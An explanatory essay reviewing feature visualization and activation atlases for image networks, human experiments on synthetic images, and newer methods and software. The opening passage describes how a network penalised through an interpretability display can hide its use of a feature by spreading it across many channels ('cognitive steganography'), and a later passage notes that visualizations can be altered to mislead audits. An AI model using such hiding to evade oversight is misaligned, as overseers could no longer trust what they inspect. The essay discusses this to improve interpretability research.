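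Suppose a classifier uses the background of a photograph to recognize a dog, and the display shows its three most important channels. Training penalizes the classifier whenever a background channel appears there. The classifier can avoid the penalty by no longer using the background, or by spreading the same information over a hundred channels whose effects are too small to make the top three. Both solutions work equally well because the penalty depends only on what the display shows. A second side note gives the term "cognitive steganography" for related ideas, after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent.

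A display that is reliable for observing a network may stop being reliable once training rewards the network for how the display looks. The trust section returns to this danger briefly, in brackets, and calls it an adversarial setting. It deserves more prominence because it concerns what happens when people act on a display.

### The technical limits of the atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* places its caveats better. In the introduction, Carter and colleagues warn that an atlas depends on the sampled data and promise more detail later. Some other caveats appear right beside the claims they limit. The authors warn about the tour's paths right after presenting them, and they call some of the class labels in early layers "somewhat chaotic", because the attributions there are small. The remaining details come after the conclusion, under "Technical Notes and Limitations".

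According to these notes, the sample must be large enough and come from the kind of images the researcher cares about. Carter and colleagues generally used a million activation vectors but often found 100,000 sufficient. Even a million can miss something rare. Suppose a small object appears in one photograph in 10,000 and occupies one position out of 196. It will appear in 100 of a million photographs, but the method keeps only one position per photograph, so the sample will contain fewer than one such vector on average. An empty area on the map therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a detector for something.

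The atlas also doesn't show how activations combine. Activation Atlas compares neurons to letters, and the atlas to a list of common words that leaves out how they are spelled. The atlas can have a cell for sand next to water, but it doesn't show which neurons that cell shares with a cell for sand alone. Nor does it help a learner understand combinations that weren't in the sample. Carter and colleagues suspect that matrix factorization could recover some of this structure, but they don't know how.

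The atlases of different layers are not aligned, so similar features appear in unrelated places. A reader who wants to follow cabbages from mixed3b to mixed5b has to find them again on each map. Atlases of different networks have the same problem. Carter and colleagues call the atlases "inadequate" for helping researchers improve a model, partly because it is hard to learn anything by comparing atlases of two slightly different models.

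The layout in Activation Atlas is very sensitive to its settings, and UMAP and t-SNE can give different results. The size of the grid cells also affects the result, as bar width does in a histogram. Suppose a cell contains 90 vectors of (10, 0) and 10 of (0, 10). Their average is (9, 1), and its picture will mostly show the first feature. With 50 of each, the average is (5, 5), a mixture that none of the photographs produced. A finer grid might separate the two groups. Some later figures make the grid finer as the reader zooms in, which helps readers notice the problem.

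Clustering algorithms would group the vectors in a more principled way, because the centre of a cluster is by definition close to activations that really occur. Carter and colleagues tried three and preferred the grid, partly because it makes zooming possible and partly because the pictures of the cluster centres looked worse to them. Their choice is an example of the selection for intelligibility that the Explainable Intelligent Systems essay describes. It is reasonable for a display meant for exploring, but it makes the atlas's clear pictures weak evidence for how clearly the network organises its features.

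According to the notes, making an atlas takes between several minutes and several hours. This limits how many settings a student can compare in a class.

### What would a reader of the figures miss?

A reader can learn some of the limits of *Feature Visualization* from its figures alone. The figures show the noise that plain optimization produces, and the caption for unit 55 lists cats, foxes and cars. But a reader who skips the text would miss the conclusion that neurons may be the wrong units, and the admission about directions.

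Someone who only uses the figures in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* would miss much more. The figures show one picture for each neuron and a score, such as 1.22, for each contribution, but they don't show how far either could be wrong. The section on trust is prose, and so are the atlas's technical notes. A reader who skips those notes sees a map with what look like coastlines and regions, and has no reason to suspect that these could look different in another run.

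An instructor could illustrate an atlas's sensitivity to settings with a figure showing two atlases made from the same activation vectors, but with different random starts or grid sizes, and ask students which features appear in both. Students would probably learn more from this than from a paragraph on the subject.

### Which checks are missing?

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, argues that interpretability research relies too much on intuition, which has sometimes produced illusory progress. They count *Feature Visualization* (2017) and *Building Blocks* (2018) among the work that depends on visualization. They argue that a vivid picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even if the picture is not faithful to the network. They want researchers to state hypotheses that could turn out false, measure the results, compare them with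 a baseline, and run controlled experiments with people.

*Activation Atlas* meets the first three of these demands with its patch experiment. *Feature Visualization* checks the guess about fur against photographs, but only by eye. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has no comparable test of its displays.

A simple baseline would be an untrained network. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a test of saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and regenerates the maps. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing much of what the network learned. The same test would work for semantic dictionaries and neuron groups. If people also found convincing stories in a random network's displays, the stories about the puppy would be weaker evidence of what the trained network does.

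None of the three articles reports an experiment with human readers, so none tests whether people can use a synthetic image to predict what a neuron responds to, whether a semantic dictionary helps them predict a label, or whether they read distances on an atlas correctly. This is the most important omission because the articles are about making networks understandable to people. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel note that researchers began to measure how well the synthetic images help people understand a unit only years after the method had matured.

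## Do the synthetic images help people predict what a neuron will do?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test whether people can use the pictures from *Feature Visualization* (2017) to predict a network's behaviour. Two larger experiments followed in 2021 and 2023. All three used the *Feature Visualization* method, but they aren't fully independent, because Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel worked on all of them.

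### Choosing between two photographs

In some rounds of the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed a participant nine synthetic images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine made to minimize that channel's activation. Two photographs appeared between the two groups, one from each end of the channel's activation range across 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The participant had to pick the photograph that strongly activated the channel. In other rounds, photographs replaced the synthetic images, or there were no reference images. Guessing would score 50 percent.

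Borowski and colleagues made the synthetic images with Lucid and the settings from the 2017 article, including the diversity term, so the experiment was a fair test of the method. They also included a few rounds with an obvious answer to check that people were paying attention.

Ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels from all nine layers. They scored 82 percent with synthetic images and 92 percent with dataset examples, and did little better than chance without reference images. With dataset examples, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident in their correct answers.

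Raw scores make both methods look better than they are, because someone who knows nothing still gets half the answers right. If a person knows the answer in a share k of the rounds and guesses in the rest, the score is

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1

On this simple model, people who score 82 percent know the answer in 64 percent of the rounds, and people who score 92 percent know it in 84 percent.

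A second experiment, with 23 participants (10 experts and 13 lay people) and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, people scored about 65 percent if it was synthetic and 73 percent if it was a photograph. This condition is the closest to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, whose semantic dictionaries show one synthetic image per neuron. By the formula above, a score of 65 percent means knowing the answer in only 30 percent of rounds.

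With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, as in the first experiment, people scored 72 percent with synthetic images and 91 percent with natural ones. The synthetic score was ten points below the first experiment's 82 percent, so that earlier figure shouldn't carry much weight. People did better with natural images in every condition.

Experts did no better than lay people, whom the researchers had simply told that a computer program had "favorite images", so students can try the task without a background in neural networks. Performance did not differ significantly between random channels and channels the researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern, but they compared only nine hand-picked channels with 36 random ones, using ten participants, and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

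The participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to work with.

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 260 paid crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. They scored 65 percent with synthetic images and 84 percent with dataset examples, an even larger gap than in the laboratory.

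### Covering part of a photograph

A person can do well on this task without knowing what makes a channel fire. Suppose the unit is the one captioned "Baseball—or stripes?", and one photograph shows a baseball and the other a lake. Someone who thinks the unit detects baseballs will pick the baseball, and so will someone who thinks it detects stripes.

The main experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues distinguishes between such guesses. It starts with a photograph that strongly activates a unit and makes two copies, each with a different part covered by a plain square 40 percent as wide as the image. Software tries every position for the square, then places it where it leaves the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. The participant has to say which copy activates the unit more.

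This tests the article's causal claim directly, because someone who knows what causes an effect should be able to predict what happens without it. Both copies show the same scene, so recognising the kind of scene that activates the unit doesn't help. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Its dataset examples show whole faces, which leaves open whether the eyes or the snout matters. If its synthetic image shows only eyes, a participant who has seen it should predict that covering the eyes will lower the activation more than covering the snout.

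Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 crowd workers. After checks for attention and effort, they analysed the answers of 50 workers in each of five conditions. The workers judged 18 units, two from each layer.

| Reference images | Score |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | about 67% |
| Nine dataset examples | 66–67% |
| Five dataset examples and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
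| None | 60% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and the synthetic images had no significant advantage over the others. The two lead researchers took the test in every condition and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the workers' low scores.

People reached 60 percent without references because some parts of a photograph are obviously more likely to matter. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well a few simple rules would do. Choosing the copy whose main object is less covered gives 63 percent, and so does choosing the copy whose square hides less contrast. People who saw the synthetic images therefore did only about four points better than a rule that ignores the unit.

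The blurred photographs pointed directly to the patch that mattered most, but people scored no higher with them than with ordinary photographs. Perhaps people couldn't find the matching patch in a new photograph, or perhaps the squares were too crude, since a square that covers an ear also covers the fur around it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limit how precisely they can cover the relevant part. If such a direct hint didn't help, the test may also be unable to detect a real advantage of synthetic images, so its failure to support the causal claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

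Difficulty also depended heavily on the unit. A unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black was easy whichever reference images people saw, but people scored below chance on another unit. Scores tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

### Other networks and less extreme photographs

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the two-photograph task again, this time on 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The largest network had about 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and two others were first trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

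None of this made units easier to understand. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet, though most differences between networks were not significant. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had hoped that larger networks might have enough channels for each feature to have its own, but they found no sign of this in the scores.

They compared synthetic images with dataset examples in only seven of the nine networks, because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for the two vision transformers. Dataset examples helped more in all seven, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The synthetic images for this ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those for every other network except GoogLeNet, which fits the idea that adversarial noise is partly why synthetic images are hard to use. Dataset examples were still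 far more helpful for this network.

With dataset examples, people's confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two networks. Students should therefore give little weight to how sure they feel about what a synthetic image means.

So far, the two photographs had come from the very ends of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task harder by choosing the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile and the weakly activating one from around the 1st. They kept the reference images the same. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 percent of photographs do, but in a collection of a million, 10,000 activate it even more.

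They ran this version on ResNet-50 and on a variant trained on images with captions. Scores fell almost to chance with synthetic images. They also fell sharply with dataset examples, and fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers didn't test synthetic images at those percentiles because the scores were already so low. Units that people found easy at the extremes were not always easy with less extreme images.

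This may be the most important result for a learner, who usually wants to know how a channel responds to ordinary photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that the harder task is fair. They found that the distribution of activations for each of 15 GoogLeNet units has a single hump with smooth tails, so they expect slightly less extreme photographs to show the same behaviour as the most extreme ones. This doesn't quite follow, because a unit that responds most to cats and slightly less to cars could also have a single hump if the two ranges overlap. The references would then show mostly cats while the test photograph showed a car. *Feature Visualization* warns about this kind of unit, and people might well fail the harder task because of it.

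### What can a defender of the synthetic images reply?

In the first two studies, people predicted better with synthetic images than with no reference images. In one experiment using the task with two photographs, synthetic images raised the score from near chance to 82 percent, so they do contain information about a channel. Borowski and colleagues had included dataset examples as a simple baseline, and were surprised when these helped people more than the synthetic images did.

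*Feature Visualization* also never tells readers to rely on synthetic images alone, and it pairs them with dataset examples, as in the lesson on dog fur. In the 2021 experiment, a mixture of the two was no better than either kind alone, but nothing else raised the score either. Borowski and colleagues left testing a mixture for future work. The article also shows the photographs before the synthetic image, and that order is lost when a screen shows all the references side by side.

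Another reply is that the tasks use extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues chose them to estimate the best performance people could achieve, and they warn that their result may not hold for less extreme photographs. This is a fair limit on the first study, but it does little to defend the synthetic images, because people did even worse with them on the harder version in 2023. However, that version didn't include GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had mostly developed the method.

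The most serious objection is that dataset examples have an unfair advantage in the first task, because they are photographs from the same end of the range as the correct answer and so look like it. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. That is a good reason to use dataset examples for that purpose, but it doesn't settle the causal claim. Photographs were also better for predicting the neuron with two pixels, but only the synthetic image isolated the cause. The test with covered photographs was meant to settle the causal claim.

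The synthetic images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, and it would be hard to make the two kinds of image more comparable. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization at the photographs' level of activation, the synthetic images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

### When software takes the test

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet with human participants would cost about $25,000. Klindt and colleagues had already looked for a calculation that could replace the participants. In 2024, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, presented one that closely matched the human scores.

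Their software uses DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two photographs, it calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If the result is Δ₊ for the correct photograph and Δ₋ for the other, the estimated chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

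A unit's score is the average of p over 20 rounds. The constant α sets how quickly p rises, and the researchers fitted α to a small part of the human data.

Their paper gives α as 0.16, which can't be right for the formula as written. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4 and p can't exceed about 0.65, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. The software presumably divides by 0.16. With Δ₊ = 0.2 and Δ₋ = −0.1, the estimate is then σ(0.3/0.16), or about 0.87.

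For individual units, the calculated scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones, close to the limit of 0.82 that the researchers estimated from the noise in the human data. They then used the software to predict which untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) later took the same approach, and its computed measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgments, though on different tasks.

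Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their score to more than 70 million units from 835 networks, using dataset examples as references. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. This is much stronger evidence that the Distill articles show a favourable case than the earlier comparison of nine networks was. In a smaller check with synthetic images as references, the score again ranked the networks in nearly the same order as the human scores did.

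The software's success also casts some doubt on the task. DreamSim only compares how images look and has no information about the unit. If that is enough to reproduce human scores, people may also be solving the task mostly by matching appearances, which would favour dataset examples for the reason given above. A high score therefore shows that a unit's photographs look alike, which can happen without training. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

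### What newer experiments change

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what it detects. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. People could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the photographs. If those references all show corn, for example, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit detects.

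This reverses the order of two networks. In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the vision transformer 80 percent, but their gains over their own baselines are about 23 and 26 points. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study therefore mean very little.

The use of weakly activating references matters less for the comparison between synthetic images and dataset examples. Dataset examples still did better by about eight points in the condition with a single strongly activating image, which had no weakly activating references to help rule out an answer. The experiment with covered photographs didn't use them either.

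*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), by many of the same researchers, also points out that a neuron may be polysemantic, so a poor score could be due to the neuron rather than the image. Sparse autoencoders may help, but the evidence from the automated score is mixed. In one layer of GoogLeNet, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel saw no strong benefit over the original channels, which already scored 0.91. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, sparse autoencoders raised the score from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

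For their main study, Colin and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders and replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. They first saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine dataset examples, and heat maps showing where the feature fired in each example. This is close to how the 2017 article recommends using synthetic images, but everyone saw all three aids together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the synthetic image contributed.

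The study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, an ordinary classifier scored 86. Four general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, one of these four. But DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task, and people's descriptions of its features agreed the least.

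## Do the synthetic images show how a network handles real photographs?

The experiments with human participants measured how much people learn from a synthetic image, not whether the network processes that image as it would a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) by using software to compare the activations directly, without human judges. They also proved a theorem about how little the most extreme images reveal about a unit.

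### Comparing activations layer by layer

The comparison, which Geirhos and colleagues call a sanity check, requires units whose purpose is already known. They used GoogLeNet's class logits because training ties each logit to one class. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same neurons in the layers before the "cat" logit. If the synthetic image for that logit shows what the network uses in photographs, it should activate those neurons too.

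For every layer, the researchers calculated three average similarities:

- between photographs of the same class, which is about the best a synthetic image could achieve;
- between photographs of different classes, which is what unrelated images achieve;
- between synthetic images and photographs of the same class.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose four neurons have activations of 9, 5, 2 and 0 on one cat photograph and 7, 6, 1 and 3 on another. Only the two weakest neurons change places, so the correlation is 0.8. A synthetic image with activations of 40, 90, 80 and 10 has a correlation of 0.4 with the first photograph. Ignoring size is useful here because synthetic images often activate neurons far more strongly than photographs do.

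The researchers then rescaled the result for each layer:

similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

A rescaled similarity of 1 means that the synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the correlation with photographs of a class were 0.13 for its synthetic images, 0.10 for photographs of other classes and 0.40 for other photographs of the same class, the rescaled similarity would be (0.13 − 0.10)/(0.40 − 0.10), or 0.1.

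Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in all of GoogLeNet's 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years. Instead, they picked ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The similarity stays near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for a synthetic image of a cat are about as close to those for a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane as to those for a photograph of a cat. The similarity rises in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

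The rise near the end is partly built into the method, because the optimization loop raises the class logit and the last layers must therefore contain something the network uses as evidence for the class. The low values before that are more informative. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image might have different edges and textures from a photograph, but argue that the layers that detect parts of objects should process the two similarly.

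### Other explanations for the low similarity

A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images might fail only because they are unlike the network's training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two unfamiliar sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled one another much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs.

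So an ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain the result. But the researchers leave open the possibility that synthetic images are further from ImageNet than any collection of photographs is. Even if they are, the warning to learners is hardly weaker, because the network would still be processing the picture as something unfamiliar.

The measure compares individual neurons, so two images with the same features in different places may get a low score. GoogLeNet's largest layer, for example, has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. Photographers tend to put the main object near the middle, while a synthetic image for a logit can fill the frame with copies of a motif, because GoogLeNet averages over positions before it computes the logits. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much position affects the score.

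The correlation also gives every neuron equal weight. Suppose only 10 of a layer's 1,000 neurons affect the "cat" logit. A synthetic image could excite those 10 and still have a correlation near zero with the photographs, because the other 990 behave differently. Photographs of one class often share backgrounds as well as objects, which makes them more similar to one another. An image that isolated the cause of a unit's activity, as Feature Visualization claimed, would leave out those backgrounds. A fairer check might weight each neuron by its attribution to the logit.

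Passing the check would not prove an image is reliable either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where all the cows stand on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass, even though the unit ignores cows. Dataset examples pass almost automatically because they are photographs, even when they suggest the wrong cause.

The check also covers only units in the last layer, while most pictures in the Distill articles show channels in hidden layers. A student could extend it to a channel in mixed4d by treating the photographs that activate the channel most strongly as its "class", then comparing their activations in earlier layers with those of the channel's synthetic image.

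### What the extremes leave open

The theorem concerns how well a researcher can predict a unit's activation on a new image. It makes the generous assumption that optimization finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, and that the researcher knows both values.

Consider a unit with a single input x between 0 and 1, and two functions it might compute:

f(x) = max(0.01x, 100x − 99)

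g(x) = 1 − f(1 − x)

The functions f and g both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. But f stays near 0 until x is about 0.99 and then rises steeply, while g rises steeply at once and then stays near 1. At x = 0.5, f is 0.005 and g is 0.995. Someone who knows only the two extremes can't tell which function the unit computes. Guessing 0.5 gives an error of 0.495 in either case, and any other guess gives a larger error for one of them.

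Geirhos and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks, no method of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. It can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Extra knowledge about the function rarely changes this:

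| What the researcher knows about the function | Can the extremes guarantee a close prediction? | Can they guarantee which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It always rises or always falls | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never bends downward | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
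| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A straight line is easy because two points determine it. The limit on steepness helps because it rules out sudden jumps. If a function rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1 and its slope never exceeds 1.2, its value at the midpoint must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the limit is 2, the midpoint value could be anything from 0 to 1.

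The result for weighted sums is more surprising. The earlier neuron with two pixels, whose activation is 3x₁ − x₂, illustrates it. With each pixel between 0 and 1, the maximum is 3 at (1, 0) and the minimum is −1 at (0, 1). A neuron that computes x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 has the same maximum and minimum at the same points. But the first neuron depends mostly on x₁ and the second mostly on x₂, so when both pixels are 1, their activations are 2 and 0.

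This failure depends on the constraint on the image. If the image has a fixed length of 1 instead, the best images for the two neurons are about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, −0.95), which reveal how the neurons differ. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could make predictions reliable in this case.

### How much does a worst case matter?

The theorem shows that the extremes can't guarantee a good prediction. Predictions from typical synthetic images may still be good, because trained units may seldom behave like f and g. People predicted activations better than chance from synthetic images, at least when the photographs were extreme. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this result and the theorem, since a person's way of reading the images may work for some units and fail for others. They add that the person has no known way to tell in advance which kind a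 unit is.

They also point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Nobody yet knows how often training produces such functions, and finding out would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem also applies to dataset examples, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave differently near those points. The theorem therefore gives no reason to replace synthetic images with photographs, and it can't explain why people predicted much better with dataset examples. The sanity check might explain that difference.

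If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, units that behave more like weighted sums should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units, using interpretability scores from an earlier experiment with human participants. They started the optimization from each unit's 20 most strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. But the distance of the whole path from a straight line, a second measure, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the scores. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

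### Exploration, not confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualization a useful tool. They recommend it for exploration, which their conference poster describes as generating hypotheses, rather than for confirmation. They also recommend always combining it with other methods, such as dataset examples.

They also changed a unit's synthetic image without changing the network's ordinary behaviour, so they warn against relying on these images to audit a network that someone else trained.

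*Feature Visualization* (2017) gave readers some of the same advice. It used photographs to check a guess about fur, and concluded that the method would never be enough by itself. In its spectrum of regularization, it also warned that weakly constrained images are "less connected to real use", which is close to what the sanity check later measured.

But Feature Visualization also claimed more than these results support. It said that optimization can reveal what a network is "really looking for", and presented its methods for reducing noise as the way to learn how networks behave in real life. Geirhos and colleagues made their images with Lucent's standard versions of these methods, though they used 512 steps instead of the article's 2,560. The network still processed the images like photographs of the same class only in its later layers, so an image can look clean to a person even when much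 of the network processes it differently from a photograph.

The check is less damaging to the article's account of how GoogLeNet builds up from edges to objects, because that account relies on separate images of channels in successive layers, which weren't tested. An image of a whole class warrants more caution because it shows one way to raise the class's logit, and the network may recognise photographs of that class differently.

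### Newer methods that stay closer to photographs

Geirhos and colleagues recommend their check to anyone who proposes a new visualization method. They see two ways forward, either abandoning activation maximization or building networks with a more restricted structure so that researchers know more about the functions they are trying to explain.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes the first approach. Its method makes the synthetic image's activations in several layers resemble those from real photographs, rather than maximizing an activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations in both images and pairs them in order from lowest to highest. If a channel has activations of 0, 5 and 1 in the synthetic image and 2, 0 and 6 in a photograph, the targets become 0, 6 and 2. The strongest and weakest activations stay where they were in the synthetic image, and only their values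 change. This discourages repeated copies of one motif, because a photograph seldom activates a channel everywhere.

VITAL's comparison with older methods supports the concern about class images. The paper used a version of the 2017 method to make images for ImageNet classes, then fed them back to the network they came from. ResNet50 assigned only 21.3 percent of these images to the intended class, compared with 99.9 percent of the VITAL images. The optimization had raised the intended class's logit, but other logits could rise further. CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, recognised 6.7 percent of the older images and 66.6 percent of the new ones, close to its 69.1 percent for real photographs.

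Görgün and colleagues also used t-SNE to map the activations in ResNet50's penultimate layer for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five clusters, while the images from the 2017 method gathered at one point away from all of them. Distances on a t-SNE map are unreliable, but their grouping suggests that the images had lost the differences between breeds. In GoogLeNet, similarity to photographs rose in the late layers, so the problem may be worse in ResNet50, although the two studies measured different things.

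VITAL doesn't report the check by Geirhos and colleagues. A good score would also mean less for VITAL than for the older method, because VITAL directly optimizes activations to resemble those of photographs. The reference photographs can bring back misleading correlations, such as between a bird and the grass behind it. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight the activations by an attribution score, so that grass gets little weight if it doesn't affect the unit.

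Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose showing a range of natural images instead of a single peak. They draw images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β controls how strongly the activation counts. Suppose three kinds of image make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of photographs and have activations of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, their shares become about 67, 18 and 15 percent. With β = 2, they become 16, 12 and 72 percent. Activation maximization would show only the third kind, while this method also shows weaker responses.

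Zhou and colleagues tested the method on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The method uses a diffusion model to represent natural images, so it has the main drawback of learned priors.

The 2017 method remains in use alongside these alternatives. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that are supposed to represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". The paper says that the images can be hard to interpret, and that their exaggerated features suggest "a degree of alignment" with the concepts. This caution is appropriate because the evidence is exploratory. A stronger conclusion would need a test on photographs, for example of whether the "boat" direction still responds to a boat on a trailer instead of on water.

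## Can the lessons still be carried out on current software and networks?

The original notebooks no longer run as published, but students can still do most of the exercises with other code. The notebooks depend on Lucid, which depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The instructions for *Lucid* require users of Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser, to enter a command that switches from TensorFlow 2 to version 1. Colab ended support for TensorFlow 1 on August 11, 2022, according to Google Colab's *Release notes* (2025), so this command no longer works. Installing the old version by hand doesn't help, because TensorFlow 1.14 needs Python 3.7 and Colab had moved to Python 3.12 by August 2025. The original developers are unlikely to repair Lucid, since Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists it as archived, with its last change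 in February 2023.

### Other versions of the code

The closest substitute is an independent copy of *Lucid* modified to work with TensorFlow 2. It lists four notebooks for *Feature Visualization*, five for *Building Blocks* and two for *Activation Atlas*, so an instructor can keep the original exercises. It comes with no guarantee, so an instructor should run every cell before class.

Lucent is the obvious choice for PyTorch, which is now the more common library. Lim Swee Kiat adapted it from Lucid, and it includes GoogLeNet and new versions of some of the notebooks. A student can draw channel 476 of mixed4a with only a few lines of code.

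Lucent's documentation describes the project as under active development, but a modified copy, made partly for teaching, describes the original as apparently abandoned. According to the copy's notes, the original fails with Colab's standard libraries because PyTorch and kornia, an image-processing library, have changed. Lucent's latest release was in May 2021 according to piwheels, which tracks Python packages, but Ecosyste.ms records a change to the code in March 2025. A student who installs the ordinary package therefore gets the 2021 version, so it makes more sense to try the repository's current code first.

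*Horama* is a smaller PyTorch library that offers a Fourier method and a newer method called MACO. Its developers recommend Lucent instead for reproducing Distill's work. Horama's Fourier function uses random crops and added noise, while the 2017 recipe uses shifts, rotations and changes of size. The function also has a "decay power" of 1.5. If this is the power of the frequency, as the name suggests, the function multiplies the wave at f = 8 by about 1/23, while the usual 1/f scaling multiplies it by 1/8. Libraries that both offer a "Fourier method" can therefore produce different pictures of the same channel.

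Horama requires Python 3.7 to 3.10, which excludes Colab's current version. Its developers also recommend Xplique, a TensorFlow toolbox that they describe as maintained.

A class that doesn't need to program can use a browser playground by Youngjin Shin, also titled *Feature Visualization*. It shows synthetic images for more than 1,500 GoogLeNet units and covers most of the objectives in the 2017 article, including channels, logits and probabilities.

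### Where do beginners get stuck?

*Feature Visualization Learning Journey* (Sattler, 2024) describes an attempt to make images like those in *Zoom In* for a four-week project in a course by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. Sattler had little experience with PyTorch, ran into problems, and wrote the account to help others with similarly little experience.

An earlier learner's account, *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, is more specific about the obstacles. The writer wanted to reproduce the method in October 2021 without relying on a large library, but almost every tutorial used Lucid. One promising alternative was billed as taking only 40 lines, but its first line imported everything from another library, fastai, so the writer couldn't tell which functions came from fastai or what they did. It also needed an old version of fastai that the writer couldn't install.

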